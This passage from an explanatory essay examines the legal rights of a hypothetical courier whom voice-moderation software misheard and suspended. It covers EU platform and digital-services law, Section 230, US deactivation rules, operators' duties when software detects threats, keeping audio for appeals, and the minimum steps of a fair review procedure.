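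Marta might even be able to challenge the cancelled order. The EU's explanatory notes to the directive define restricting an account as any limit on someone's ability to work through it, including their access to assignments, and cancelling an order takes away an assignment. A court could well decide that losing one delivery is nothing like losing an account. But if Marta won, operators in the EU would need a person to approve such cancellations whenever the courier was the one accused.

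If the software inferred from Marta's tone of voice that she was angry, the operator also broke the directive's ban on processing data about workers' emotional state. Her agreement wouldn't be a defense, because under the notes, workers' consent is not a basis for processing their data. The ban on processing private conversations probably wouldn't help her, since the call was about a delivery. But platforms must also give workers a private channel to talk to each other and must not monitor it.

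Marta would get written reasons no later than the day the suspension began, and a contact person with the authority to discuss it. The operator would have two weeks to answer her request for a review, but her suspension lasts only one week, so an on-time reply could arrive after it had ended. If the operator can no longer correct a decision that infringed her rights, it has to offer adequate compensation, which may be the most useful right for short suspensions.

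Operators will probably try to use an exception to the duty to give written reasons. It excludes "business users", a term from a 2019 regulation for people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform as part of their trade. This is narrower than National Law Review's reading that the duty doesn't cover independent contractors. A self-employed courier whose app sets the fee and finds the customer may not be a business user. Business users have separate rights to reasons and a complaints process under the 2019 regulation, and the exception doesn't affect the rule that a human must decide on suspensions.

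None of this helps customers. If the software had misheard the customer instead and closed her account, she couldn't use the directive at all.

### Why the Digital Services Act may miss the call

Many people would expect the appeal rights in the EU's Digital Services Act to apply here. Hosting services, which store information for their users, must explain a restriction on a user's content or account and state the facts, the rule and whether software was involved. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also accept free appeals for at least six months, and they can't decide those appeals by software alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decision isn't binding.

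But a phone call between two people isn't stored content, and the Act's definition of an online platform covers services that spread information to the public. Its explanatory notes exclude private messaging. A delivery company might also argue that the Act doesn't apply to it at all, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service, not just a digital one. Marta probably gets nothing from the Act for her ended call, and she would have a difficult argument over the suspension. The Act is more likely to require a statement of reasons for a typed message, because the operator stores it.

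Games are more likely to fall under the Act, and Roblox already reports its EU appeals under it. For voice chat, much may depend on who can join, because the notes treat a group as public if it admits people automatically. That seems to fit a match between strangers better than a private party of friends. A player muted by software over a misheard joke could therefore have clearer appeal rights under the Act than a courier who loses a week's pay.

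### Deactivation and immunity in the United States

No general federal law entitles an American independent contractor to an explanation or an appeal, but some places have their own rules. Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, generally requires 14 days' notice of a deactivation, the records behind it and a way to challenge it. A company can skip the notice for egregious misconduct, which it would probably consider a threat against a customer to be. California's Proposition 22 requires an appeals process for app-based drivers whose contracts a company terminates, but a suspended courier still has a contract.

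Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. About one in seven of all the workers surveyed were therefore deactivated and later cleared. This figure covers deactivations of every kind and relies on workers' own accounts, so it isn't an error rate for live referees, but it suggests that Marta's problem would be familiar. A new International Labour Organization treaty on platform work could set a minimum standard worldwide, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

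If Marta sued, the operator might rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users say. The law also protects a service that restricts material in good faith because it considers the material harassing, violent or otherwise objectionable.

The second protection was written for restricting access to "material", so it fits a blocked chat message well, an ended call less well, and a suspension worst. Marta's complaint about a suspension would be about lost work and perhaps a broken contract. Section 230 also doesn't cover what the operator itself says. If the operator told the customer, "We ended your call because the courier threatened you," Marta could try to sue over that sentence.

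### When the operator hears a threat and does nothing

Now suppose the customer threatens Marta. The software flags the call, nobody acts, and the customer hits her at the door.

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers. But someone who takes on the job of protecting another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or the other person relies on the protection. Marta could argue that she went to the door because the app, which she knew was listening, gave no warning.

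Section 230 makes such claims difficult. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed but didn't. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim that Yahoo had carelessly handled the removal, because removing posts is a publisher's work, but let her pursue a claim based on the promise. In 2024 the same court let a claim go ahead against Yolo, a messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban harassers.

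An operator's promises may therefore matter more than what it hears. DoorDash said in 2024 that staff would investigate every incident its tool identified, and a courier could try to hold a company to a statement like that. An injured person could also claim that the company failed to warn them. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim against the owner of a modelling website. The owner allegedly knew that two men were using the site to find victims, but it had learned this from an outside source, not by monitoring messages, so the case only partly resembles Marta's.

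The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require services to monitor everything, and they don't lose their legal protection just because they voluntarily look for illegal content. A hosting service that becomes aware of a likely crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities, though a live call may again fall outside the rule. The Platform Work Directive is more promising because it requires platforms to take preventive measures to protect their workers from violence and harassment, including effective ways to report it. This covers only couriers who count as employees, and the directive doesn't mention listening to calls. Still, an operator that ignored the flag would struggle to argue that it had taken preventive measures.

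Linklaters' *Addressing online harms in real-time* predicted that voice moderation would help game companies cope with pressure from the Digital Services Act and Britain's planned online safety law. Britain passed that law in 2023, but its duties don't cover live voice calls between two people. Team chat in games isn't exempt, so British law puts more pressure to act on a game studio than on a delivery company.

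The hard part is deciding when an operator "knows" about a threat that only software has detected. If every faint suspicion counted as knowledge, a company with 400,000 calls a day would know of many threats, most of them false alarms, and would cut off innocent people to protect itself. But if a flag counted only after a person had read it, a company could advertise that it listens to every call while employing nobody to respond.

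A fair middle position is that the duty begins when a flag passes the operator's own threshold for danger. The operator could then send Marta a warning and let her drop the order without losing pay. It needn't end the call or punish anyone. A mistaken warning does little harm, so the operator has little excuse for not sending one. Letting her drop the order without penalty matters too, because drivers told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides for fear of lower ratings.

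### Keeping the audio long enough to appeal

Marta's appeal depends on a few seconds of recorded audio. Under the GDPR, she can request a copy of her data, including her recorded voice, but the operator normally has a month to respond. The Platform Work Directive also lets a court order the operator to disclose evidence in its control. Neither option helps her if the operator has already deleted the recording.

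An operator that keeps flagged clips until the deadline for appeals stores only a tiny share of what people say. If it handles 400,000 one-minute calls a day, flags one in a thousand and keeps 30 seconds around each flag, it stores a little over three hours of audio a day, compared with about 6,700 hours if it kept every call in full.

If the phone system records the two sides of the call separately, Marta can listen to her own side and leave the customer's, which may include private details, to the reviewer. Her side alone is enough to check for a misheard word, but it is less useful when the meaning depends on what the customer had just said.

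If the clip no longer exists, the operator should withdraw the penalty. Otherwise it could delete evidence to protect people's privacy and then benefit because nobody can check its decision. Operators would need to keep only the flagged clips, and a legal time limit could stop them from keeping those for years, so this rule need not encourage them to hoard recordings.

Deleting everything except flagged clips hurts people whom the referee fails to protect. If the software misses a customer's threat to a courier, no recording of it is kept. An operator could instead keep all calls encrypted for a day or two and let either person save a call by reporting it. This is worse for privacy than immediate deletion, but the courier may not think of saving evidence until she gets home.

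### The least a fair procedure needs

For Marta, a fair procedure would have to include at least the following:

- The operator tells her the same day which words it attributes to her, which rule they broke and whether a person has checked.
- A person who can reverse the software's decision listens to the audio before any suspension starts, and asks the customer what happened if the recording isn't clear.
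- A different person hears her appeal and answers well before the suspension would end.
- If the operator was wrong, it pays for the cancelled order and the lost days, which it can estimate from her usual earnings.
- It removes the flag from her record and corrects the example in any training data, so that the next version of the software doesn't learn that "meet" means "beat".

A dangerous courier could keep working while a flagged call awaits human review. In an urgent case, the operator could block new orders for an hour or so while a person listens to the clip, and pay the courier for that time if the flag turns out to be wrong. Where the law requires a human to decide even on a temporary block, the operator would need someone on duty. An operator that can analyse every call as it happens can probably afford to have a person listen to the few that might lead to someone losing their job.
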